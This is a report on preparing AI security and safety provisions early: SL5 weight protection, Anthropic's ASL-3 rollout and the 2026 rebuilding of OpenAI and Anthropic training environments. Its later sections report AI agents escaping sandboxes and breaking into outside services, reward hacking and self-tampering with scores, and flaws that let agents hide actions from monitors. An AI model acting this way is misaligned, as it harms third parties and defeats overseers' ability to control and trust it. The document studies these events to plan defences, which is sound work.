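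The March 2026 draft covers only the requirements with long lead times: buildings, hardware procurement, and the staff and procedures to run a secure site. Developers also need many other controls but can add them later. Thiergart and colleagues say the long-lead items can't be retrofitted at short notice. They want developers to have the option of reaching SL5 in 2028 or 2029, which they call preserving "optionality", but they don't ask every developer to operate at that level now. A developer that waits until 2028 to choose a building site loses the option, however much it then spends.

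Nevo uses the same reasoning in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to propose a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, with support across all four. The programme would let the US government and industry defend AI systems against the most capable states if that became strategically important.

### The building and its network

Rooms that hold protected systems must be fully enclosed, with no gaps in the walls, floor or ceiling and, where safety codes allow, no windows. All electronics give off faint radio signals, and a skilled attacker can sometimes recover data from them. Shielding keeps these signals in, and Thiergart and colleagues want it designed into the building from the start as far as practicable. The racks that hold the most sensitive chips need their own shielding that cuts the power of escaping signals by a factor of 10 billion over a wide range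 of frequencies.

Inside the protected network, the model's weights stay in a smaller area called a *weight enclave*. Hardware at its edge limits how fast data can leave. This works because a model is far larger than the text it produces. If the weights take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits), a thief who had defeated every other control would need about 185 days to send them out at 1 million bits a second. The same connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second. At 1 billion bits a second, the thief would need less than five hours. The draft doesn't set a limit, since the right one depends on the model's size and the threat.

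The limit affects where a developer can build. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and two enclaves can't have a direct network connection. Anything too large for the slow outbound link has to travel on encrypted physical storage. Under SL5, a company with chips in three cities linked by fast fibre may therefore be unable to train a model across all three. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this as a major open question and ask for other designs. A developer choosing between one large site and several smaller ones has to decide years before anyone answers that question.

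### Chips and staff for a secure site

SL5 requires accelerators with an identity key, attestation and tamper protection. Each accelerator must also control its own memory, so that even a fully compromised host computer can't read the weights, and must encrypt the data it sends to other accelerators. The developer should raise these features with the chip maker before *tapeout*, when the maker sends the finished design to the factory, and write them into its purchase contracts.

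The security features in Nvidia's Blackwell chips can help an honest cloud company prove where a chip is, but they don't meet the requirements for keeping out a hostile state. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the chips' memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected environment in the host's processor rather than on the accelerator itself, and commercial designs don't claim to resist physical attack.

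Developers may be able to work around part of the gap by running only large, pre-checked blocks of code that can't leak data, either alone or in combination. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it would complicate the developer's own software.

An SL5 site needs only enough new chips for itself, so its wait depends mainly on the 1 to 4 years of design time, not on how long it takes to replace the world's old chips. If a manufacturer starts in December 2026, suitable chips could arrive between December 2027 and December 2030. The later part of that range is too late for 2028 or 2029, and Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of such chips as another open question.

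Staff also take time to prepare. Only people with the highest of five levels of clearance may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. A site that keeps one such room open around the clock has to fill two posts for 168 hours a week, which takes at least nine people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. The developer must find, vet and train them before activation. Spending more doesn't speed this up much, because background checks depend on other people's replies.

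### Activating SL5 within months

The draft's target is to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's page at the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a range of three to six months. On either timeline, anything that takes longer has to be ready before the decision. The table shows one plausible division of the work.

| Part | Ready before the decision | Left for activation |
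|---|---|---|
| Building | Shielded rooms, secure entrances, space for outer fences | Final inspection, alarms and guards on duty |
| Network | One site large enough for the enclave, hardware limits on outgoing data | Disconnecting outside links, moving the weights in |
| Chips | Built-in keys, memory control and encrypted links | Turning the features on and testing them |
| Staff | Enough vetted people, trained in the procedures | Restricting access and starting the two-person rule |

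Suppose a developer wants SL5 working by 1 January 2029. If activation takes six months, it must decide by 1 July 2028. If the building takes 30 months, construction had to start by 1 January 2026, two months before the draft appeared. The developer can still reach SL5 in 2029 if it finds a suitable existing building or finishes a new one faster.

A three-month activation would let the developer decide as late as 1 October 2028, which suits a developer that expects little warning. But it would have to finish in advance every job that takes four or five months, and pay for that work even if it never activated SL5. The carrying cost would therefore be higher than with a six-month target.

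### Whether the early spending is worthwhile

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate what SL5 would cost, so a developer has to make its own estimate. Suppose an ordinary building costs $2 billion and an SL5-ready one costs $2.3 billion. If the developer builds the ordinary one and later needs SL5, it will have to build a second one for $2.3 billion, but it can use the first for less sensitive work. If the first is still worth $1.5 billion for that, the late change costs a net $0.8 billion.

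Leaving out the harm and other costs, building the secure data centre first saves money when *p × q* is above 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. If the old building is worth only $0.5 billion, that threshold falls to about 0.17. If it keeps its full value of $2 billion, the developer saves nothing by building the secure one first. A fast-growing company can probably fill any data centre it owns, so the savings alone may not justify preparing every building.

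The better reason to prepare a site early is the time it saves. While the second building is being built, the developer must either keep valuable weights in a place that can't protect them or stop using the models. Preparing one site in advance avoids most of that delay. Preparing ten would be wasteful, because a developer that needs SL5 only for its most capable models can keep running the others elsewhere.

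The early work could still prove inadequate. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks can stop a determined intelligence service, and they think government help may be necessary. They also have no reliable way to detect poisoned training data, which could bring an attack into the site through an approved channel. Under the draft, a company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and they ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. The question is reasonable because the same company wants to start using the site.

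The draft, which is only version 0.1, acknowledges all of this. But the Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the present course, AI companies will automate AI research before they reach SL5. If that is right, it would be a mistake to wait for a finished standard before working on the building and the chips, though detailed procedures can wait for later versions.

The hypothetical developer with the office agent is too small to influence Nvidia's designs or build an SL5 site. It had planned on two years or more before it could prove which chip and software ran its model, but it could probably do so within months if it rents Blackwell or newer chips and asks the cloud company to turn on attestation. It should require attestation in its next rental contract, because a cheaper contract for older chips could leave it without the feature until the contract ends.

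## Keeping an unused provision ready, and recognising a wrong guess

A developer that writes attestation into its chip rental contract may not have to show anyone a proof for two years. By then the engineer who arranged it may have left, and a software update may have broken the program that checks the proofs. Someone has to keep the provision working while it is unused and notice if it was the wrong thing to build.

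### An owner, a trigger and a review date

Each provision needs one named owner and a deputy. If a whole team owns it, each member can assume that someone else is looking after it. The owner also needs the authority to run tests that inconvenience other people.

The owner then sets the *trigger*, the event that starts activation. It should be specific, because people will argue about whether a vague event such as "the risk becomes serious" has happened while time runs out. It also has to come early enough to finish activation before the safeguard is required. Suppose a policy requires a safeguard once a model scores 80% on a test of some dangerous ability, scores have been rising by 5 percentage points a month, and activation takes three months. The trigger should be no higher than 65%, and somewhat lower if scores might jump.

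Finally, the owner sets a date for deciding whether to keep, change or remove the provision. The cost of building it no longer matters then. Suppose the agent platform has spent $1 million on its identity field and has $0.25 million of upkeep left to pay. The field would still save $11 million if the need arose and the field fitted it. Keeping the field is worthwhile if the chance of both happening is above 0.25 ÷ 11, or about 1 in 44, whereas building it was worthwhile only if that chance was above about 1 in 7.

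Most provisions will meet such a low standard, so the owner should count all the resources each provision uses, including the time other engineers spend working around it.

### A 48-hour plan that took nine days

Suppose a developer says it can disconnect a training cluster from the internet and have training running again within 48 hours. Nobody has tried it, so the person responsible for the plan orders a drill.

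| Step | Plan | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Reach someone who can order the isolation | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Cut every connection to the internet | 10 hours | 1 day |
| Supply the software that training used to download | 12 hours | 4 days |
| Replace an outside login service | Not in the plan | 2 days |
| Restart training and check the results | 24 hours | 1 day |
| Total | 48 hours | 9 days |

The only manager who could give the order was on a flight. The engineers didn't finish cutting off the internet until the end of the second day, 36 hours later than planned, and a dangerous model would have kept its access until then. Training was then idle for another seven days. If each idle day costs $500,000, those seven days cost $3.5 million, and in a real emergency somebody would probably suggest reconnecting the cluster.

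The developer gives two more managers the authority to order the isolation. It also moves the login service inside the cluster and keeps local copies of the software, which it refreshes every month. The engineers think these changes will cut the total to three days. The plan should still allow nine days until another drill shows otherwise, so if the developer must be training offline by a fixed date, it should start the isolation nine days earlier.

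A first drill on 50 of the cluster's 5,000 machines would have exposed the missing software and the problem with the login service for much less money. It might not have revealed problems that appear only at full scale, such as a storage system that slows down when thousands of machines read from it at once.

### Anthropic's early use of its ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards before it knew whether it needed them. They were meant to make it harder to use a model to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and harder for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal the model's weights. Anthropic would need them for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use such weapons.

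According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 safeguards, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to apply the safeguards to its next, most advanced model whether or not tests showed they were necessary. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the tests, and Anthropic couldn't rule out that it needed the safeguards.

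The policy at the time required ASL-3 unless Anthropic had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. This is a sensible trigger. Anthropic found that testing takes longer to settle a model's status as the model gets closer to a threshold, so waiting for a definite answer may mean applying ASL-3 too late.

By the launch, Anthropic had prepared:

- classifiers, which are AI models that read requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons
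- slower monitors that look for harmful conversations afterwards
- a way to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a *jailbreak*, a method of prompting that gets around the protections
- exemptions for vetted organisations with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous subjects
- more than 100 security controls, including a second person's approval for access to the weights

Anthropic had also tested the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, which didn't need them, so any flaws posed little risk. It worked with HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding security flaws, and paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. This bounty and other tests turned up a small number that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes. Its announcement said that acting early let it refine the protections "before we needed them".

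The main drawback for users was that the classifiers sometimes blocked legitimate requests, though Anthropic expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It called the extra computing "moderate" but gave no figure, so outsiders can't work out how much it takes to maintain the protections. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold, but it set no date for deciding.

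The launch is good evidence that a developer can have safeguards ready before a test result requires them. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because Anthropic both built them and judged them adequate.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, its policy still included a promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. In its rewrite of 24 February 2026, Anthropic weakened that promise and put more weight on a published roadmap of safety goals and on *Risk Reports*. The policy also sets out a process for outside review of these reports. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

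thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Anthropic with delivering ASL-3 but says it is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and isn't doing enough early work on ASL-4, the next level. Giving up hard commitments is a real loss because a firm promise to pause gives staff a strong reason to finish a safeguard on time, whereas missing a roadmap goal may lead only to an awkward report. A developer should write down what it will do if a trigger occurs before the safeguard is ready, such as holding back the release until a named executive explains the decision publicly.

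It should also state the trigger in full instead of referring to "the threshold in our policy". The Anthropic change log lists four more versions between the February rewrite and 8 July.

### Tesla's in-car computers

Tesla made a similar bet when it installed computers in its cars for software it hadn't finished, though the computers weren't a safety provision. In October 2016 it announced that every car it was producing "will have the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a level of safety well above a human driver's. *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech* (Fehrenbacher, 2016) reported the announcement the same day, and Electrek reprinted it. Tesla sold the software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), for as much as $15,000.

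Tesla then changed the hardware several times. In 2024, its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that people who had bought FSD with older hardware might need an upgrade, according to CPM Legal's *Court Certifies Damages and Injunctive Relief Classes Against Tesla*, a page by lawyers for the owners. In April 2026, he said that Hardware 3, the computer Tesla installed between 2019 and early 2023, "simply does not have the capability" to drive without supervision (Quartz, 2026). Hardware 3 moves data in and out of memory an eighth as fast as its successor, Hardware 4.

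Musk said about 4 million cars would need new computers and cameras. Fewer owners have a claim to a free upgrade, because not all of them bought FSD. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla offered discounts to owners who traded in their cars, and Musk spoke of setting up "micro factories" in large cities to replace the parts.

By August, Tesla still wasn't offering the replacement. Stumpf describes in *One Owner Just Did What Tesla Couldn't* how a Polish hacker, Mike Gapinski, fitted a Hardware 4 computer and new cameras to his 2022 Model 3. He reused the existing camera cables with adapters, and the car drove, though it reported some faults. One car altered by an expert is little evidence of what it would cost to alter millions, but it suggests that the rest of the car wasn't the main obstacle.

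On its October results call, Tesla skipped a shareholder question about when owners would learn whether they could get a free upgrade. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company answered other questions that had less support. According to UA.News' *Tesla did not answer shareholders about possible free HW3 upgrade*, Musk had suggested in July that an upgrade might make sense at some point, perhaps straight to a later computer.

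The courts haven't settled the matter either. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025) allowed some California customers to sue as a group over Tesla's claims, without deciding whether the promise was true. An appeals court threw out that order on 16 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Nearly 7,000 owners have joined a claim in the Netherlands. In Austria, lawyers for hundreds more said in November that they were preparing a suit because Tesla had refused to fix the cars, as finanzen.at's *Tesla-Aktie gibt nach* (2026) reports.

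If new parts and labour cost $1,500 a car, an illustrative figure, upgrading all 4 million cars would cost $6 billion, and upgrading a quarter of them would cost $1.5 billion.

Tesla also has a fair technical reason to wait. In October its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, expected unsupervised driving to reach the first customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027. Until it does, nobody can be sure that Hardware 4 is good enough, and Tesla could end up upgrading the same cars twice. The same uncertainty undermines the company's 2016 claim that its hardware was sufficient, because it had no way to confirm this before it had software that could drive unsupervised.

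### Four ways a provision fails

Poor fit, as in Tesla's case, is one of four ways a provision can fail. For each, the table gives a sign that the provision's owner can look for.

| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't fit the need | A trial version of the safeguard needs something the provision lacks | Change the provision while few units have it, or make the part replaceable |
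| It decays because nobody tests it | The last successful drill is older than the last big change to the system | Test after every big change, and repair what breaks |
| It gives attackers an opening | Someone uses a feature that should be idle | Close the route until activation, and send an alarm if anyone tries it |
| It creates false confidence | A plan or release decision counts the provision as a working safeguard | Report only what the latest drill achieved |

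An AI developer can often check the fit earlier than Tesla could, because a trial version of a safeguard may take only days to write. To test the log that traces agents, a colleague can invent an incident and try to investigate it using only the log. If the colleague can't tell who authorised a payment, the log needs another field.

Decay is harder to see because nobody complains when an unused provision breaks. Suppose each big change to a system has a 10% chance of breaking the procedure for isolating it. After 12 changes without a test, the chance that the procedure still works is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Some tests can run automatically. The maker of the office agent could send a harmless signed update to 1,000 installed copies every month and count how many accept it within seven days. If only 930 do, about 7% of customers would probably still have a dangerous flaw a week after the maker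 released a fix.

Anyone who steals the signing key could use the same updater to attack the system. A stop control could likewise let an attacker halt every agent at once, and China has raised a similar concern about secret access through Nvidia's chips. The developer can reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve each use. Misuse is also easier to spot because an idle feature has no ordinary traffic in which an attacker could hide. Even one attempt to use it outside a scheduled test deserves investigation.

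False confidence in a provision can make a developer less safe than if it had built nothing. For example, before the drill, a manager might have approved a riskier training run because "we can isolate the cluster in 48 hours", but chosen a smaller run if there had been no plan. An accurate status report would have listed "isolation plan written, never tested" before the drill and "nine days in the last test" after it.

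### When a poor first version blocks a better one

A flawed provision can get in the way of a good one, although the case for starting early rests on the assumption that it wastes money at worst. Once a company has some kind of log, its managers may refuse to pay for a better one, much as the workaround for sharing IPv4 addresses made moving to IPv6 less urgent. And if customers have written programs that depend on a bad format, the company has to support it while they move to the new one, as happened with MCP's first method of registering clients.

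The decision rule can include this cost. Let *b* be the extra expense of getting a wrong provision out of the way. The company pays it only if the need arises and the provision doesn't fit, so building early is worthwhile when:

*c + k + p(1 − q)b < p·q·(L + H − a)*

For the identity field, suppose *b* is $2 million, mostly for engineers who maintain two formats. The minimum chance of fit, *q*, that the company needs then rises from about 0.34 to 0.44. At *q* = 0.4, the field passed the original rule because its $1.5 million cost was below the expected saving of $1.76 million. It now fails because the expected cost is $1.98 million.

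The objection is strongest for formats and protocols that outsiders build on. A developer can limit the damage by publishing the first version as experimental, giving it a version number and announcing in advance when support will end. Customers will then be less surprised by the change, though some will still miss the date.

It is weaker for provisions that stay inside the developer's own systems, where a rough version can be a useful step. In May 2025, Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights were only preliminary. But to set them up, the company had to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic also regards the limits as preparation for possibly moving the weights to a network with no outside connection.

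## Adding what was missing: the 2026 rebuilding of training environments

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to add safeguards to training environments that their researchers were already using. Over the summer, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. They also broke into four other unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside organisation's environment. In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been offline.

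An *RL environment* is a practice task for reinforcement learning (RL), together with the software the model uses to attempt it and the program that scores the result. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, nearly every post by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer got five to ten comments asking why the companies didn't just disconnect these environments from the internet. The engineer explained that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments.

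Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams inside them. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that he doubted the extra security would justify the expense. OpenAI later took its models offline anyway, but it has described using software and network controls, which fall short of the physical security that SL5 requires.

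### Anthropic's repairs before the incidents

Anthropic had started repairing its training environments months before July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a small repair in February, during the training of a model called Mythos Preview. The company saw signs of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task. It went back to a saved copy of the model, which limited the loss to three days of training, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn the behaviour again.

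By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. Some training runs had also accidentally scored the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company traced this to several configuration errors and found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

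In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process while the environments' owners tested and repaired them. Every environment must now follow an agreed specification, and a repaired one needs a new certificate before a training run can use it. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

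The freeze kept the number of environments from growing during the repair. Suppose a company has 5,000 environments, adds 500 a month and can check 1,000 a month. It needs ten months to check them all if it keeps adding unchecked ones, but five if it stops. The common specification should also make the next repair take less work, because engineers can write a new check once and run it on every environment.

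To see what flawed environments could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it tampered with its own scoring. No production model that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that training on a concentrated set of flawed environments is dangerous, but not what would have happened if Anthropic had left the flawed 10% mixed in with the rest.

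Anthropic began a separate security effort in early April. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers into security and safeguards, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other changes, the company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity.

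This effort began more than three months before the July disclosures, so its cost isn't part of the response to them. It was still a retrofit, made after Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because it was using so many autonomous agents itself. The trouble arose in evaluations, which Anthropic says it overlooked in this work, especially those run by outside organisations.

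### OpenAI's first pause

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company restored a more limited and secure way to run code "fairly quickly". Engineers then reviewed individual training runs, evaluations and experiments to decide which could resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

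The new rules required stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model. OpenAI also designed the network so that compromising a single workload or supporting service wouldn't be enough to open a route to the internet. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of permanent privileges. Work with Astra, and all other work related to cyberattacks, had to meet the strictest requirements.

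As part of this rebuilding, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned RL run for longer. When it announced the pause on 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. Safety and alignment work moved first. OpenAI doesn't explain this order, but it makes sense because the company needed the results of that work to judge whether other training could safely continue.

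OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It may be easier to bring one large run up to a new standard than many small ones that different researchers have set up in different ways. The company said the rebuilding had caused "great cost and delays", without giving a figure. OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, partly because of Astra's hacking ability, so the incident can't account for the whole delay.

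### What the new monitoring does

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every training run that used tools. In the new system, detectors that need little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute to read the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

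OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, though it says the figure varies a lot between workloads. The percentage applies only to inference, and an RL run also uses computing to adjust the model's weights. If a $100 million run spends $60 million on inference, monitoring all of it would cost about $12 million, or 12% of the cost of the run.

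OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, which would have given the team more than 30 hours to stop them before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be.

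### Anthropic's repairs after the incidents

Anthropic paused outside organisations' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. While the evaluations were on hold, it built a classifier to detect when a model probes its environment aggressively or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

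Anthropic also searched records of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own isolation software to reach outside systems. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise elsewhere. By 31 August, both internal and external cybersecurity evaluations were running again.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It couldn't reuse the classifier from the evaluations unchanged, because training could teach a model to evade the classifier if doing so raised its score. Anthropic therefore adapted the classifier to avoid creating that incentive. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting human review or a newer classifier.

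Because the disclosed incidents happened in an outside environment, Anthropic needed other organisations to change too. It asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with weakened safeguards to turn off internet access by default and check the configuration before each evaluation. It also asked them to confirm that the task can be solved, since agents often look for another route when it can't. Anthropic could ask each partner directly and decide whether to keep giving that partner access.

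### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI replaced the live internet in its training environments with what it calls an "offline world", a large indexed collection of saved web pages. Models can still practise searching and using applications there without affecting real websites. On 20 September, one model found a way out of it, according to OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

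OpenAI had written a *safety case*, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, for the training run. In an incident report quoted by NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company says the safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second held better on this occasion, since an alert arrived within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

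The run nevertheless continued for about two and a half hours. An automatic stop didn't trigger, so staff had to end the run by hand, and OpenAI has since revised its procedures for doing so. A control that works within 35 seconds of an order, like OpenAI's Control Room, is little help if the order takes two hours to arrive. A drill should therefore measure the time from the first sign of trouble until the agent stops.

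OpenAI looked back through its records and found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says the monitoring had rated some of these cases less severely than the company expected. In some, the agent failed to get the information it was looking for, and the reviewer took this as a sign that the agent hadn't reached the outside service, even though its requests had gone out.

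OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause was to last until the company had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The wider pause may have been shorter, because the company decided on it only after stopping the affected run.

*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that OpenAI will not resume training the model from the September incident, even though the company's scoring had correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI instead planned a new run with additional alignment measures and tests. It hasn't said how much training it discarded.

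### Testing the rebuilt environments

After July, OpenAI reduced the connections between its training environments and the internet but kept some for measurements, logs and logins. During the September pause, it gave teams of AI agents a lot of computing power to look for weaknesses. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all the services that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company then installed patches and restricted the network further.

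The agents also found flaws in the software that separates them from the underlying computer, and a way for supposedly isolated agents to exchange messages. In its October statement, OpenAI said they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would have noticed.

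One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the bug in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version, so users of the released versions didn't have the fix. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* says they released updated versions after OpenAI reported the flaw. A developer repairing its training environments can make a similar error by fixing a shared template and forgetting the copies that researchers made from it.

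METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, carried out the only outside check of OpenAI's internal system described in these reports. On 22 October they announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Indian Express, the two organisations hadn't verified the patches.

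The findings matter because a safety case that relies on monitoring fails if agents can avoid the monitor. But the review took place before the October restart, so the results don't show how secure the environments were afterward. To establish that, METR and Redwood would have to repeat the review on the new system, including the patches.

By 18 November, OpenAI had three main barriers around its models: restricted permissions, virtual machines that separate a workload from the physical computer, and network controls that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These layers matter most during research because, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a model may not have finished its safety training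 at that stage.

Anthropic had begun limiting internet access for its newest models about two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement, according to InfoCom. OpenAI intends to keep its training offline until its other safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't said what would justify this. Without a stated test, OpenAI will find it harder to defend staying offline when researchers or competitors press it to reconnect.

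### Which costs came from being late

Some of the companies' 2026 spending was the extra cost of adding safeguards late. They would have spent the rest whenever they started. The table separates the two as far as the published information allows.

| Cost | Published size | Would building earlier have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training and evaluations | OpenAI: two weeks in summer, up to 11 days in September. Anthropic: several weeks for riskier environments | Probably much of it |
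| Moving existing workloads into new environments | None | Mostly |
| Abandoning the model from the September incident | None | Probably |
| Searching past activity and informing outsiders | OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations | Partly |
| Reassigning engineers at Anthropic | Roughly 150 people | Partly, since the security work needed staff anyway |
| Monitoring at OpenAI | Roughly 20% of the inference it covers | No |
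| Continuous testing by AI agents at OpenAI | "Substantial" computing | No |
| Safety reviews at OpenAI | No figure, but they slow releases | No |

In the formula for *L*, *D·w* covers the pauses and *N·u* covers the migration. The offline world would have cost money whenever it was built, so only the extra expense of building it in a hurry counts as a cost of lateness.

The distinction affects what a developer should build early. Suppose monitored inference costs a developer $20 million a month, so monitoring adds $4 million a month. Starting the monitoring seven months earlier would cost $28 million. If two pauses leave the developer's computers idle for a total of 25 days, at $1 million a day, they cost $25 million. On these invented figures, early monitoring would cost $3 million more than it saved, even if it prevented both pauses.

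As a provision, the developer could give every environment the same connection point for a monitor, keep the records, and leave the expensive monitoring off until its models become dangerous enough to need it. If this cost $5 million and prevented only half of the idle time, it would still save $7.5 million overall. It would also avoid much of the work of connecting each old environment separately.

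Damage to outsiders could easily exceed all of these sums. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, during a review of past activity, and told the government on 10 September. The Australian authorities say the agent didn't access anyone's personal data. OpenAI had kept the records that made the discovery possible, but apparently nobody had examined them closely enough in June.

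Neither company has published an estimate of what building the safeguards earlier would have cost, so the 2026 costs can't show how much it would have saved. Nearly all the figures come from the companies, which have reasons to present their response as thorough and their losses as the result of caution. Outsiders can't check the 20% figure or the length of most of the pauses.

An environment built in 2024 might also have failed. OpenAI's first offline version lasted only until September, when a model found a gap in it, and the company's AI agents were far better at finding such gaps in 2026 than in 2024. Early work would probably have made the later repairs smaller, because engineers could have strengthened existing boundaries rather than adding them under pressure. Early work is much less likely to have made the repairs unnecessary.

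### An order of work for a retrofit

Neither company published general instructions for repairing a running research system, but their experience suggests an order that other developers can use:

1. **Stop the riskiest uses.** Begin with workloads that combine a capable model, the ability to run code and a connection to outside systems. Keep their logs and saved models, because investigators will need them.
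2. **Restore a narrow path.** Give researchers one tightly restricted way to run code, so that they can resume some work and engineers have a single route to protect.
3. **Migrate by priority.** Move safety work first, then the workloads that matter most to the company. Ask each owner whether a workload is still needed before spending time on it.
4. **Test the new environment.** Have people and AI agents try to get out of it, and time how long staff take to notice and stop them. Give every remaining connection its own test, including those for logs and logins.
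5. **Reopen in stages.** Restart a few workloads under close watch, write down what would make you stop again, and add the rest gradually.

The hypothetical developer that left offline training out of its $3 million budget can use this order if it later needs the feature. Suppose it has 40 workloads and two teams of engineers, and each team takes three days to move one workload. The six safety workloads will be ready after 9 days and all 40 after 60. If the owners agree to drop ten that they no longer need, the migration takes 45 days.

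Testing after the first two workloads are migrated would let the teams correct the common design before they copy it 28 more times. If the developer tests only at the end to save time and finds a flaw in that design, the teams may have to change all 30 workloads. They should also keep testing after reopening. OpenAI had tested its environments during the summer pause, and a model still found a gap three weeks after the large run restarted.

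A developer can prepare for the first two steps before an incident. It can keep a list of every workload that runs code or reaches the internet, with the name of someone who can stop each one. It can also build one restricted environment that researchers use for a small experiment each month. This costs far less than moving every workload in advance, and it gives the developer somewhere safe to continue its most important work if it has to stop the rest.
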